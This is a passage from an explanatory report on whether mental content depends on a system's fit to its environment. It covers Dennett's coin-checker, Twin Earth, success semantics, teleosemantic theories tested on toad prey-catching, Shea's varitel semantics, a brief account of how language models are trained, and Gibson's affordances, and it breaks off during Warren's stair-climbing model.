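# Does a system's mental content depend on its fit to its environment?

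## The question and the terms it needs

Beliefs, perceptions and desires are about things. A belief that the bakery is shut is about the bakery, and whether it is true depends on whether the bakery is shut. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they disagree about where it comes from and what determines which thing a given state is about. Some answers appeal to how the system that has the state fares in its environment. The dispute is easiest to explain using a machine far too simple to have a mind.

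Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes the part of an American soft-drink machine that accepts or rejects coins. He calls it a two-bitser, after "two bits", old slang for a quarter. A US quarter puts the device into a physical state he labels Q, which we naturally read as meaning "a US quarter is here now". Some slugs (worthless discs of the right size and weight) also put it into Q, and it rejects the occasional good quarter. The owners accept these errors because a better sensor would cost them more than the slugs do.

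Now someone moves the device to a drinks machine in Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Only the design and writing differ, and standard vending machines detect neither. So when customers put in quarter-balboas, the device enters the same physical state as it did with US quarters, and the customers get their drinks.

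What is that state about before and after the move? Before the move, it seems obviously to be about US quarters. If it is still about US quarters in Panama, the device is wrong about nearly every coin put into it, even though it does everything its new owner wants. If it is now about quarter-balboas, the device is nearly always right, and a tourist's US quarter now counts as a slug. But then the state's meaning has changed although nothing inside the device has. Dennett adds complications. Suppose the device has a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of use in the US, and nobody resets it before the move. Should the first quarter-balboa be added to that count? Does it matter whether the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas or it arrived by mistake? Philosophers who agree on every physical detail of the story answer these questions differently,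 and some deny that there is always an answer.

### Content, error and fit

Mental content is what a mental state is about, or how it represents things as being. Content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for a state with that content to be accurate. For example, the belief that it is raining in Lima is accurate only if it is raining in Lima. Misrepresentation occurs when the world does not match a state's content. So the dispute over Q is about whether its correctness condition requires the coin to be a US quarter, a quarter-balboa, or just any disc with the right dimensions.

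A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, which is surprisingly hard to do. Suppose a state is about whatever causes it. Quarters cause Q, but so do balboas and good slugs. Q then means "quarter or quarter-balboa or slug of that kind", and a slug in the slot makes it true. Any other cause would also become part of what Q means, so the device can never be wrong. A state that could never be wrong does not represent things as being one way rather than another. It is just an effect from which an observer may be able to work out the cause. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In one sense of "means", a doorbell's ring means that someone is pressing the button, but only while the wiring is sound. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ring does not mean this at all, so it cannot mean it falsely.

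Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, after the string of "or"s. To solve it, a theorist must say which causes of a state are what it is about and which are sources of error, without assuming from the start that the state means "quarter". One attractive way to separate the two is by success. The owner loses a drink when a slug causes the state but not when a quarter does, so perhaps the state is correct when it does its owner (or its user) some good.

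A system's niche is the part of the environment that matters to its success, together with the ways of acting that the environment offers it. The two-bitser's niche includes the coins in people's pockets and what the local bank will give for them, but not the scenery. Fit is how well a system's states and actions serve it in its niche, by whatever standard of success a theorist names. One theorist may name survival and another the satisfaction of desires, but for the two-bitser the only plausible standard is its owner's profit. Fit comes in degrees and is a property of the whole system, whereas accuracy is a property of individual states. If its owner tolerates a few slugs, a two-bitser can fit its niche well enough and still sometimes be in error.

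### Original and derived content

One quick answer to the puzzle is that the two-bitser has no content of its own. When Dennett raised the vending machine in a discussion of misrepresentation, Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that the mind works with inner symbols, immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because artifacts have only derived intentionality. In this report, a thing has derived content if its content comes from the purposes of those who make or use it, and original content if its content doesn't come from anyone else's purposes.

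An encyclopedia is the standard example of derived content. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and consult it for that purpose. Putting the text into a computer that answers typed questions seems to change nothing important. A chess program does a little more, since some of its states track the positions of the pieces and others track possible continuations, but it is still somebody's tool or toy. If this is right, what Q means in Panama is up to the people who use it there, and the answer doesn't matter much.

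Dennett extends his argument about the coin checker to people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, lands on a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist with special apparatus could tell from horses. He looks out of a window at one. Does he falsely believe that he sees a horse, or truly believe that he sees a schmorse? Fodor, Dretske and others, as Dennett reads them, hold that some fact about Jones settles which he believes, however hard it may be to discover. Dennett thinks we interpret Jones by the same rules we use for the coin checker, and that these rules may not give an answer.

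He argues for this with a story about a robot. Someone who wants to see the 25th century builds a machine to carry her hibernating body until 2401. It must find energy, avoid dangers and perhaps form alliances with other robots, all without her help. Its purpose is to preserve her, so anyone who denies that artifacts have original content must say that its "plans" get all their content from her. But on Richard Dawkins's picture, natural selection produced human bodies as machines for preserving genes. If serving another's interests makes the robot's content derivative, then our content should be derivative too.

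Dennett sees a gap in the argument. The robot's engineer had plans of her own, while genes have no plans and selection has no foresight. A defender of original content can therefore say that human thoughts derive their content from nothing that already has content, which is roughly what "original" was supposed to mean. Dennett answers that natural selection, which recognizes good designs without representing them, has the better claim to original intentionality. Still, the story makes it hard to deny a system original content just because somebody built it. Dretske conceded, in a letter that Dennett quotes, that an artifact might acquire original intentionality by learning from its environment, though it could not have any when it was first made.

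### Twin Earth, and what it leaves open

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, and internalism is the view that it does not. The standard argument for externalism comes from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound with a long formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". He sets the case in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth, with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applies to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, because each speaker uses it for whatever is the same liquid as the one around him. The two men's inner states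 therefore do not fully determine what the word applies to.

Putnam's argument is strictly about words. He held the two men's psychological states constant to show that what the word "water" refers to still differed between them. Many philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, go further and extend the argument to beliefs. If Oscar's sentence "water is wet" is about H2O, then presumably the belief it expresses is too.

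The argument does not depend on success. Both liquids quench thirst, both men wash and cook equally well, and each fits his niche as well as the other. They mean different things because the chemistry of their local samples differs. Someone who took thirst-quenching as the standard of success, and success as the source of content, might well conclude that the two men mean the same thing by "water", namely a liquid that is good to drink. Another of Putnam's examples supports the same point. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms, as it does when anyone else uses it. His own dealings with trees could hardly explain that. An externalist therefore need not appeal to fit, and anyone who thinks fit matters to content needs a further argument.

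### Four claims that need separate arguments

The phrase "mind depends on the environment" can express any of these claims:

- What a state is about depends partly on the environment.
- What a state is about depends on the system's success in the environment.
- Whether a system has a mind at all depends on its fit to the environment.
- Whether a system is an agent depends on its fit to the environment.

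Success in an environment is a relation to that environment, so anyone who thinks content depends on success is an externalist. Twin Earth shows that an externalist need not accept this dependence. Whether a system has a mind is a separate question. The owner of a two-bitser can count its successes without supposing that it thinks. A philosopher might hold that success determines which content a state has, but that consciousness or the right inner organization distinguishes minds from coin sensors like the two-bitser.

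An agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one in which things merely happen, and theorists differ over what this takes. A system can apparently have either agency or content without much of the other. A paralysed woman composing a letter in her head has plenty of mental content, though she does very little to her surroundings. Some philosophers would say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is acting, but few of them would credit it with beliefs about sugar. An argument that fit makes a system an agent may therefore leave open what content its states have, if any.

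The term "fit" is also ambiguous. A sailor washed up on a strange coast may fit his new surroundings very badly and still think about his home port. It is hard to see how he could if content or mentality required a good fit to the present environment. Most defenders of these claims therefore have to say which environment they mean and at what time. Some look to the past, and in particular to a trait's proper function, which is the effect that explains why traits of that kind were selected or kept.

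This report uses the term "relational account" for any view on which content or agency depends partly on how a system is related to its environment. No school uses that name. The term covers views known as success semantics, teleosemantics, ecological psychology, enactivism and interpretivism, and many of the philosophers and psychologists who hold them would object to being grouped together.

The idea that mind is an adjustment to surroundings is much older than these schools. Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1855, defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations" and denied that any definite line separates mental life from life in general. When a stag smells a stalker and bolts, the link in the animal between smelling and fleeing corresponds to a link in the world between scent and danger. Spencer had to explain why a storm-glass,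 whose crystals also change with the weather, is not alive. He replied that the weather changes the glass and nothing further happens, whereas in a living thing the first change causes a second, which fits what is about to happen outside. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Spencer's version*, cautiously names Spencer as the first to put an idea of this kind at the centre of a theory of mind's place in nature.

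John Dewey, the American pragmatist, kept Spencer's emphasis on living in an environment but changed the account of adjustment. In *The Need for A Recovery of Philosophy* (1917) he wrote that adjustment "means not passive acceptance" of the environment but acting so that its changes take a favourable turn, and he called success and failure the primary "categories" of life. For Spencer, as Godfrey-Smith explains in *The question of correspondence*, a later chapter of the same book, a state of mind helps an organism to adapt and often also corresponds to outside conditions. Dewey meant his account of how thought deals with problems to replace the idea that thought's job is to correspond to the world. So the first two major versions of the idea disagreed about whether fit brings accuracy.

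### How a language model works

Language models raise these questions in a new form. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with, in current systems, billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, a program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again.

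Post-training is further training with a different signal. In one common method, people compare answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answers those people prefer more likely. In another, a program checks whether a solution to a math problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful outputs more likely. Developers usually keep the parameters fixed once the model is in use, so a conversation changes the text the network receives but not the network itself.

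For many jobs, developers also place the model in a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. If the model outputs a command to search a folder, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the text for the next step. Success means predicting the next token well in the first round of training, getting a rater's approval or passing a test in post-training, and doing what the user wants when the model is in use. A developer can also move the same parameters from a harness for answering customers to one for repairing code, much as the owner of a two-bitser can ship it from one country to another.

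## Content fixed by success and by selected function

The idea that a state is correct when acting on it is useful is much older than the two-bitser. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, sketched a version of it in his opening paper for the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). His example is a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it doesn't eat them. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are harmless, the chicken just misses a meal. Ramsey therefore suggested that any actions that are useful if and only if p "might be called a belief that p", and that the belief is true if p.

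This rule allows for false beliefs. If spoiled grain made the chicken sick and the caterpillars were harmless, the grain helped to cause the belief. But avoiding the caterpillars still benefits the chicken only if they are poisonous, so the chicken falsely believes that they are poisonous. The rule gives the belief a less specific content than Ramsey's example implies, because avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they had barbs that stuck in the throat. Strictly speaking, the chicken believes only that they are bad to eat.

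### Beliefs and the desires they serve

J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a general theory of belief, now known as success semantics. According to his 1990 formulation, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action fulfils that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes and then criticises this formulation in *Success semantics*.

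Suppose Ana believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. She wants something sweet, so she opens the cupboard. She would succeed if the cookies were there, but also if there were only chocolate, so we can't tell from this action alone which of the two she believes. But the same belief would combine with other desires to cause other actions. If she wanted to keep the cookies from her brother, she would lock the cupboard, and if she wanted to count them for a bake sale, she would count what was on its shelves. Neither action would succeed if the cupboard held only chocolate. All of these actions would succeed if and only if the cookies were in the cupboard, so that is what she believes.

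If Ana's brother has already eaten the cookies, she will be disappointed, and success semantics rightly counts her belief as false. The belief's content depends on what would make her actions succeed, not on how often they do. Someone whose plans nearly always fail can have beliefs as definite as anyone's, so the theory doesn't require believers to fit their environment well.

One objection is that no action's success depends on a single belief. Even if Ana's belief about the cookies is true, she may fail to get them if she is wrong about where the kitchen is or which door opens the cupboard. The standard reply is to compare many actions. Call the belief about the cookies B1. One action succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are all true, another if B1, B4 and B5 are, and so on. The content of B1 is what it contributes to success in every case, given that the other beliefs are true. The contents of those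 other beliefs are also unknown at the outset, so the theorist has to solve for all the contents together, as with simultaneous equations. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but nothing in the method ensures that the equations have only one solution.

In a harder case, all of Ana's beliefs about the cookies, the cupboard and the kitchen may be true, but she still fails because someone has locked the cupboard without her knowing. Whyte replied that people also act on the belief that nothing physical will get in their way. In Ana's case that belief is false, so her failure does result from a false belief.

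Nanay objects that no belief can be both what Ana needs to believe in order to try opening the cupboard and what guarantees her success. If the "no-impediment" belief is only what she needs in order to try, it need not guarantee success, because people often attempt things that they think have only a fair chance of working. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to her others, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory is empty. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* defends the guarantee by treating most of the relevant beliefs as implicit, so Ana need not have represented every possible obstacle. That makes the theory more believable as psychology. It is less clear that it answers Nanay's charge of emptiness, since we still need a way to tell which implicit beliefs Ana has without asking what her success required.

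Nanay himself gives up the general theory. He keeps success conditions for the states that guide action most directly, such as those representing the properties of a cup that matter to someone reaching for it, and he holds that correct states of this kind make success more likely. He presents this as a return to Ramsey, who on his reading ruled out extending the idea to beliefs expressed in words. This reading is a little too strong, since Ramsey said that he preferred to discuss those beliefs and added that their importance lies in their causes "and more especially their effects". Nanay's narrower theory also leaves a belief such as that the bakery is shut to be explained by some other theory. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that even the revised versions leave serious problems unsolved.

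Another objection is that explaining the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires uses one kind of content to explain another. What would fulfil a desire depends on what the desire is for, which is its content.

Whyte's answer was to look at how desires end. Eating usually ends a desire for food, and it also makes a person more likely to repeat whatever led to the meal. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* observes that a pint of sour milk might end the desire too, but would not encourage anyone to do the same thing next time. So perhaps a basic desire is for whatever outcome both ends it and reinforces the behaviour that produced it. This can't be quite right either, because someone who wants real butter but can't taste the difference will be satisfied with margarine. Whyte proposed asking what would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. But a sharper sense of taste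 might also change what she wants, and if we count only the improvements that help her tell butter from margarine, we have already assumed that she wants butter.

David Papineau tries to avoid the circularity by appealing to history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that, on his account, a desire is for the effect that led some past process of selection or learning to favour the ability to form such desires. A desire is for food, for example, because getting food is what made the desire worth having. Beliefs then get their truth conditions in roughly the way Whyte proposes. Critics reply that many desires, such as the desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, have no such history. Papineau could answer that concepts get their content from their role in basic desires and beliefs, and that people then recombine them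 freely, though the details would need working out. A harder problem is that a desire for food has a chain of useful effects, from reaching and eating to absorbing nutrients and having more offspring, and selection favoured the desire because of all of them. Papineau says the content is the most immediate effect specific to that desire, but philosophers dispute whether this picks out just one effect.

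### Millikan: from function to correctness condition

Ruth Millikan's theory also appeals to history, but it applies to creatures that may have no desires. It belongs to a family of theories called teleosemantics, which derive the standards for correct representation from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why there are still hearts, so only the pumping is a heart's proper function. An item can fail to perform its proper function and still have it. For example, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemantics tries to explain error in thought as a consequence of this kind of biological failure.

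Most beliefs, such as one about this morning's bakery, are too new for natural selection to have favoured them. But individual learning can also establish functions. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds derived proper functions, which an item gets from the functions of the device that produces it. If a brain mechanism has the function of producing beliefs that suit the current surroundings, each belief it produces can have its own function, even if nobody has held that belief before.

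Millikan's favourite cases are simpler. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. On her theory, every representation has a producer and one or more consumers, which selection or learning has designed to cooperate. Here the producer is the beaver that slaps, and the consumers are the beavers that hear it. For a representation inside an animal's head, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a mechanism that moves the limbs.

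To find what the splash means, we first ask what the consumers' response, diving, is for. It is for escaping danger. We then look at the past occasions on which diving benefited beavers enough to help explain why they still do it. These may have been a minority, since perhaps most splashes were false alarms and the dives wasted energy. We ignore the false alarms because they don't help explain why the habit survived.

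Millikan calls the conditions that had to hold for diving to do its job in the way it historically did "Normal conditions", with a capital N to distinguish them from usual or average ones. One of them, that there was danger near the splash when it happened, is the splash's correctness condition. A splash therefore means roughly "danger here, now", and a beaver that slaps its tail at a floating log has misrepresented the log as a danger.

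The other beavers also needed oxygen in the air to escape, but we don't want the splash to be partly about oxygen. Several of Millikan's interpreters would count only conditions specific to the signal, those that do not Normally hold when there is no splash. This excludes oxygen, which is always present.

The theory also includes a mapping rule, which assigns meanings to a whole set of signals at once. A splash at another time and place, for example, means danger at that time and place. In the honey bee's waggle dance, the rule also relates the length and direction of one part of the dance to the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. Their flights find food in the Normal way when dances and nectar correspond according to the rule. The rule therefore gives a meaning even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

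In this theory, content depends on past success. A beaver's splash is about danger because earlier beavers benefited when splashes coincided with danger. Beavers today need not benefit, and the signal need not be reliable, as long as it coincided with danger often enough for the habit to spread. But standard theories of this family deny content to a creature that formed by chance, even if it exactly resembled a human, because it has no history of selection.

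In later work, including *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau treats monkeys' alarm calls in the same way and holds that the responding monkeys' behaviour determines what a call means. Millikan rejects many readers' view that, on her theory, consumers alone determine content, and her more recent work gives more weight to how producers make their signals.

### Dretske and Neander: what a state is supposed to detect

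Other theories begin with the producer of a representation. Dretske starts from indication, the sense in which a ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door. In his strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of that condition is one when the state occurs. Indication therefore can't be false, but a state can fail to perform its function of indicating something, just as a gland can fail to perform its function. Dretske proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

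He then found a problem with his own proposal. Certain ocean bacteria cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north, leading them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This looks like a clear case of natural error if the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they represent it correctly even though the bacteria die.

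The same difficulty arises for people. When someone sees a chair across the room, her visual state indicates the chair only by way of light reaching her eyes, so a theory of content must explain why the state represents the chair and not the light. Dretske answered in 1986 that determinate content requires a capacity to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a creature can keep learning new cues for a chair, there is no fixed set of cues that its state could represent instead. This answer is doubtful, and it seems to deny determinate content to innate perceptual systems. Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

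Karen Neander also focuses on the system that produces the representation, but she replaces indication with causation. A sensory system may have the function of responding to something by going into a certain state, and the state then represents whatever the system has the function of responding to. If selection favoured a visual system for going into state R in response to red things, then R represents that something red is present. The system also responds to the light that travels from the red thing to the eye. Neander adds that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the red thing, and not the other way round, so R represents the red thing rather than the light.

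Neander's condition is demanding because selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. If an animal's eyes do not respond to whether something is nutritious, its visual state can't represent nutritiousness, however important nutrition was to its survival. Millikan disagrees, and the debate has mostly used small amphibians as examples.

### What does the toad represent?

Philosophers usually describe a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things, but the behaviour of toads is better documented, thanks to the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes a design in which flat black shapes circled a common toad at constant speed against a white background. The experimenters counted how many times the toad turned towards each shape in a set period,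 such as a minute.

*Correlation Analysis of Prey Feature Detectors in Toads* (Ewert, 1978) describes two series of moving shapes, each starting with a small square. In the "worm-like" series, the side parallel to the movement grew to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its original length while the other side stayed the same. In the "antiworm-like" series, the side at right angles to the movement grew instead. Toads turned more often towards shapes stretched along the direction of movement, up to a point, while stretching a shape across that direction weakened or abolished the response. A worm-like bar and an antiworm-like one can have the same size, colour and speed, and differ only in their orientation relative to their movement. Changes of speed did not generally disrupt the discrimination. When a large enough object moves past, a toad crouches or otherwise avoids it.

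So "small, dark and moving" is too crude a description of what makes a toad hunt, since an antiworm-like bar can be all three and elicit no response. But when a toad turns towards a piece of black card, what does its visual state represent?

For Millikan, the signal's consumer is the toad's prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to feed the toad. It fed the toad in the past because there was food where the signal indicated. The signal therefore represents food at that place, and the toad is mistaken about the card. For Neander, the visual system's function is to respond to something like a small elongated thing moving along its own length. The card is such a thing, so the toad is right about it and merely unlucky that it is card.

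Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Its visual system enters the prey state in response to the wrong kind of shape, which is misrepresentation on her theory.

Other philosophers have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes both the features that cause the state and the benefit that explains it. Manolo Martínez suggests that the state represents the natural kind whose members tend to have all of those properties, which would be something like "fly". On either proposal, a toad that hunts a piece of card is mistaken.

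Fodor thought the range of candidates showed that functions cannot determine content. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the small dark moving things in a frog's pond are flies and all the flies are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then the same as snapping at small dark moving things, and equally good for the frog. No fact about survival settles whether selection favoured the detector for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. But the two descriptions disagree about errors, because responding to a pellet is a mistake only if the detector is for flies. So if the function depends on how we choose to describe it, the content does too.

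In a real pond the two properties do not always occur together, but a version of the problem remains. Selection favours a trait for the whole chain of its effects. In Neander's example, a change in antelopes' blood increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them move to higher ground, where they find better pasture and so become healthier. All of these effects help the trait to spread. Likewise, the toad's detector responds to a shape, which helps the toad to catch something, which feeds it.

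Millikan and Neander each choose a link in this chain on principle. Millikan takes the condition that explains the consumer's success, and Neander takes the condition the producer can respond to. Fodor's charge that the choice is arbitrary therefore fails against either theory taken alone. But Millikan and Neander choose different links, and the toad's history is the same on both theories, so we need some other reason to prefer one principle.

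Neander argues that vision science needs her answer. Standard theories of vision explain how an animal works from edges, shapes and movements towards properties that matter more to it, and a theory on which the toad's visual state represents only food seems to leave out the edges, shapes and movements. Ewert's experiments fit this argument, since they investigate exactly which shapes the toad can tell apart. But they don't refute Millikan, who agrees that the card's shape causes the state but holds that what causes a representation may differ from what it represents. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is chow in a certain direction, since it can't see that something is nutritious.

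Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's answer harder to accept. The kimu are colour-blind animals, but a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They like being in it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. But a kimu with the mutation may never have met a snorf, and would happily walk up to a red flag planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf. It seems much more natural to say that the kimu sees red, which is the answer Neander's theory gives.

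Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than looking at something red. But liking to look at red things is reason enough to climb a hill. She also assumes that we attribute content to make the animal's behaviour look reasonable, while Neander wants to explain how its visual system works. If these purposes are different, each may need its own attribution of content.

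Millikan's theory also risks making content too specific. A toad gets no benefit from an infected worm, or from a healthy one with a crow beside it, so the theory may imply that the toad's state means "uninfected food, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could only have the function of producing a state with that content if it were sensitive to signs of infection or crows, which it isn't. This is plausible, but it makes content depend partly on the abilities of the system that produces the state, as her critics wanted.

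Some philosophers, such as Dennett, accept that the toad's state is indeterminate and regard this as harmless. Bergman (2021), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. A person can say that something looked like food and turned out to be card, which gives us far more evidence of what they believe. Fodor also thought that humans were different. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote his comparison of frogs with Macbeth, who sometimes mistakes the mere appearance of a dagger for a dagger but can recover from the mistake. Fodor thought that frogs have no way to tell flies from pellets.

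### Shea's varitel semantics

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) also appeals to success, but it drops the division into a producer and a consumer of representations. Brains are highly interconnected, so it is often hard to find a part that only consumes them. Shea starts with what the whole system achieves and asks which relations between its inner states and the world explain how.

The outcome the system achieves must be a task function, which has two requirements. The first is robustness, meaning that the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. Critics such as Michael Rescorla think this sets too low a standard for representation.

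The second condition is that some process has stabilised the outcome, so that its past effects help to explain why the system now produces it. Natural selection can do this over generations. Learning can do it within a life, as when a rat keeps using a route that has led to food. Shea adds persistence. An animal that feeds itself stays alive, and so is still there to feed again, and this counts even without offspring or learning. He also accepts functions that come from a designer. These additions matter for the general question, because they allow content to depend on an individual's own success as well as on its ancestors'. (Whether training does the same for a language model is a further question.)

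The inner states, which Shea calls vehicles, must also stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, often a correlation. If a group of a rat's neurons becomes more active when food is near, other processes can use that activity to control where the rat goes. A vehicle may correlate with many things, such as the food, its smell and the time of day. It represents the one whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. The toad's task is to get food, so Shea's account seems to favour something edible, rather than a mere shape, as the content of the toad's state. Shea may therefore inherit some of Millikan's problems.

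The other relation is structural correspondence. A rat can take the shortest route to a place, or a detour if that route is blocked. If relations among the rat's neural states mirror the distances between places in a maze, and the rat uses those relations to choose its route, then the states represent the places and how far apart they are, much as a map does. The "vari" in the theory's name refers to the variety of relations that can constitute content.

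Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, accepts this as a careful method for deciding when to describe a process as a representation. But she objects that it still pairs patterns in the outside world with physical items inside the head, and then treats those items as bearing content and thereby causing action. She argues that this confuses two kinds of explanation. Hibernation explains why bears eat a great deal in autumn, but temperature, light and the state of its body cause a particular bear to eat on a particular day. Similarly, a scientist may call a group of a frog's neurons a fly-tracker to connect their activity with the frog's feeding, but the neurons are driven by whatever is in front of the frog's eyes at the time. On this view, "fly" is part of the scientist's description and has no causal role in the frog.

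She doubts that robustness can close the gap. One image classifier may recognise dogs only in clear pictures, while another with the same architecture also recognises them in noisy ones because its training was more varied. It would be odd to say that only the second pursues a goal. Similarly, if Fred wants cake but is easily distracted and forgets about it when the phone rings, he did still intend to get it.

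Shea could answer the last example fairly easily. He leaves aside cases in which consciousness helps to determine content, and a condition on the simpler contents of brain processes need not determine when a person intends something. The classifiers are harder for him to answer, because robustness comes in degrees and whether a system represents something presumably shouldn't depend on a few extra training pictures. But robustness is only one of his conditions, and he could accept that some cases are borderline.

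Shea's answer to the main objection would have to concern what contents explain. His realism is about vehicles, which he describes as "individuable physical particulars that bear contents", and these particulars interact and cause movements. He need not say that the distant food, or the content "food", causes the movements. The content explains why movements with those causes so often end at the food. Even a complete description of the neurons alone would miss this, because the pattern includes the rat's interactions with things outside it. Salay also argues that parts do not cause wholes to act, just as moving feet are part of walking and don't cause it. That seems right, but one part of a rat can still cause changes in another, which is all that Shea's vehicles have to do.

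Salay can still say that this makes content a useful description of a causal process, which is close to Dennett's view and weaker than the realism Shea wants. To defend that realism, Shea could borrow an argument from Bielecka and Miłkowski. In it, Alice waits at a bus stop for a service that the company cancelled the day before. Her behaviour is sensible but will fail, and we can't explain both facts without supposing that she has something wrong. This shows only that Alice, the person, misrepresents her situation. But Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that people sometimes learn from mistakes without being aware of it, and that we explain the improvement by supposing that an inner model has become more accurate.

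The argument does not extend to every creature that responds usefully to its environment. Bielecka and Miłkowski themselves say that simple tracking, such as a bacterium's movement along a chemical gradient, may need no representation. There is good reason to think that a rat has inner states that can be wrong if it changes its idea of where to look when it finds its food gone. The case is weaker for Fodor's frog, which would keep snapping at pellets all day.

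## Mind as a relation between an organism and its niche

Millikan, Neander and Shea ask what a state inside the toad is about, whereas ecological psychologists and enactivists start with the toad and its pond together and ask what the toad can do there. Many of them doubt that anything inside the toad is about flies, food or shapes. They still think the toad perceives, and some think it has a mind, because they take perceiving to be a way of dealing with one's surroundings that needn't involve accurate or inaccurate inner states.

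### Gibson's affordances

The American psychologist James Gibson invented the noun "affordance", and in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is level, flat, large and rigid enough to hold an animal up. How large and rigid it must be depends on the animal, since the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a dog. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but climbing to a toddler, so we can't tell from its height in centimetres alone whether a particular person can sit on it.

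Ecologists already distinguished an animal's niche, or how it lives, from its habitat, or where it lives, and Gibson proposed that a niche is a set of affordances. He added that some niches may still be empty, so a niche in his sense is not the world as an animal experiences it, and he warned against confusing the two.

Affordances also stay the same when an animal's needs change. The psychologist Kurt Koffka thought that a postbox attracts us only when we have a letter to post. Gibson replied that it always affords posting letters to people who write letters in a community with a postal system. An affordance can therefore depend on social institutions as well as on the object and the animal. In a country without a postal system, the same metal box would not afford posting letters.

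Gibson's account of perception is more controversial. He thought that we normally see what we can do with a thing and may never notice its colour, shape and size separately. On the orthodox view, we take in those qualities first and then work out what we can do with it. According to Mace, Gibson's main claims are that perception is direct, that no images or representations come between the perceiver and the environment, and that memory contributes nothing to perception. On his account, the information is already in the light. As someone walks towards a wall, for example, its texture spreads outwards in her field of view, and does so explosively just before she would hit it. An open doorway expands in a different way, so she can steer by the difference without first calculating how far away anything is.

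### Warren's stairs

The best-known test of these ideas is Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984), which reported three experiments on how people see steps of different heights. In the first, as *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes it, Warren divided the participants into a short group and a tall group and asked them to judge whether they could climb various steps. He showed each step several times and treated the height that a person judged climbable half the time as that person's critical height.

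Tall people had greater critical heights, but when Warren divided critical height by leg length, the groups no longer differed significantly. According to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*, both groups switched from "climbable" to "unclimbable" at about 0.88 of their leg length, which Warren calculated by subtracting sitting height from standing height. Someone with 75-centimetre legs would therefore switch at 66 centimetres, and someone with 90-centimetre legs at about 79.

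Warren also had a biomechanical model that predicted the boundary:

critical height = leg length + upper leg − lower leg

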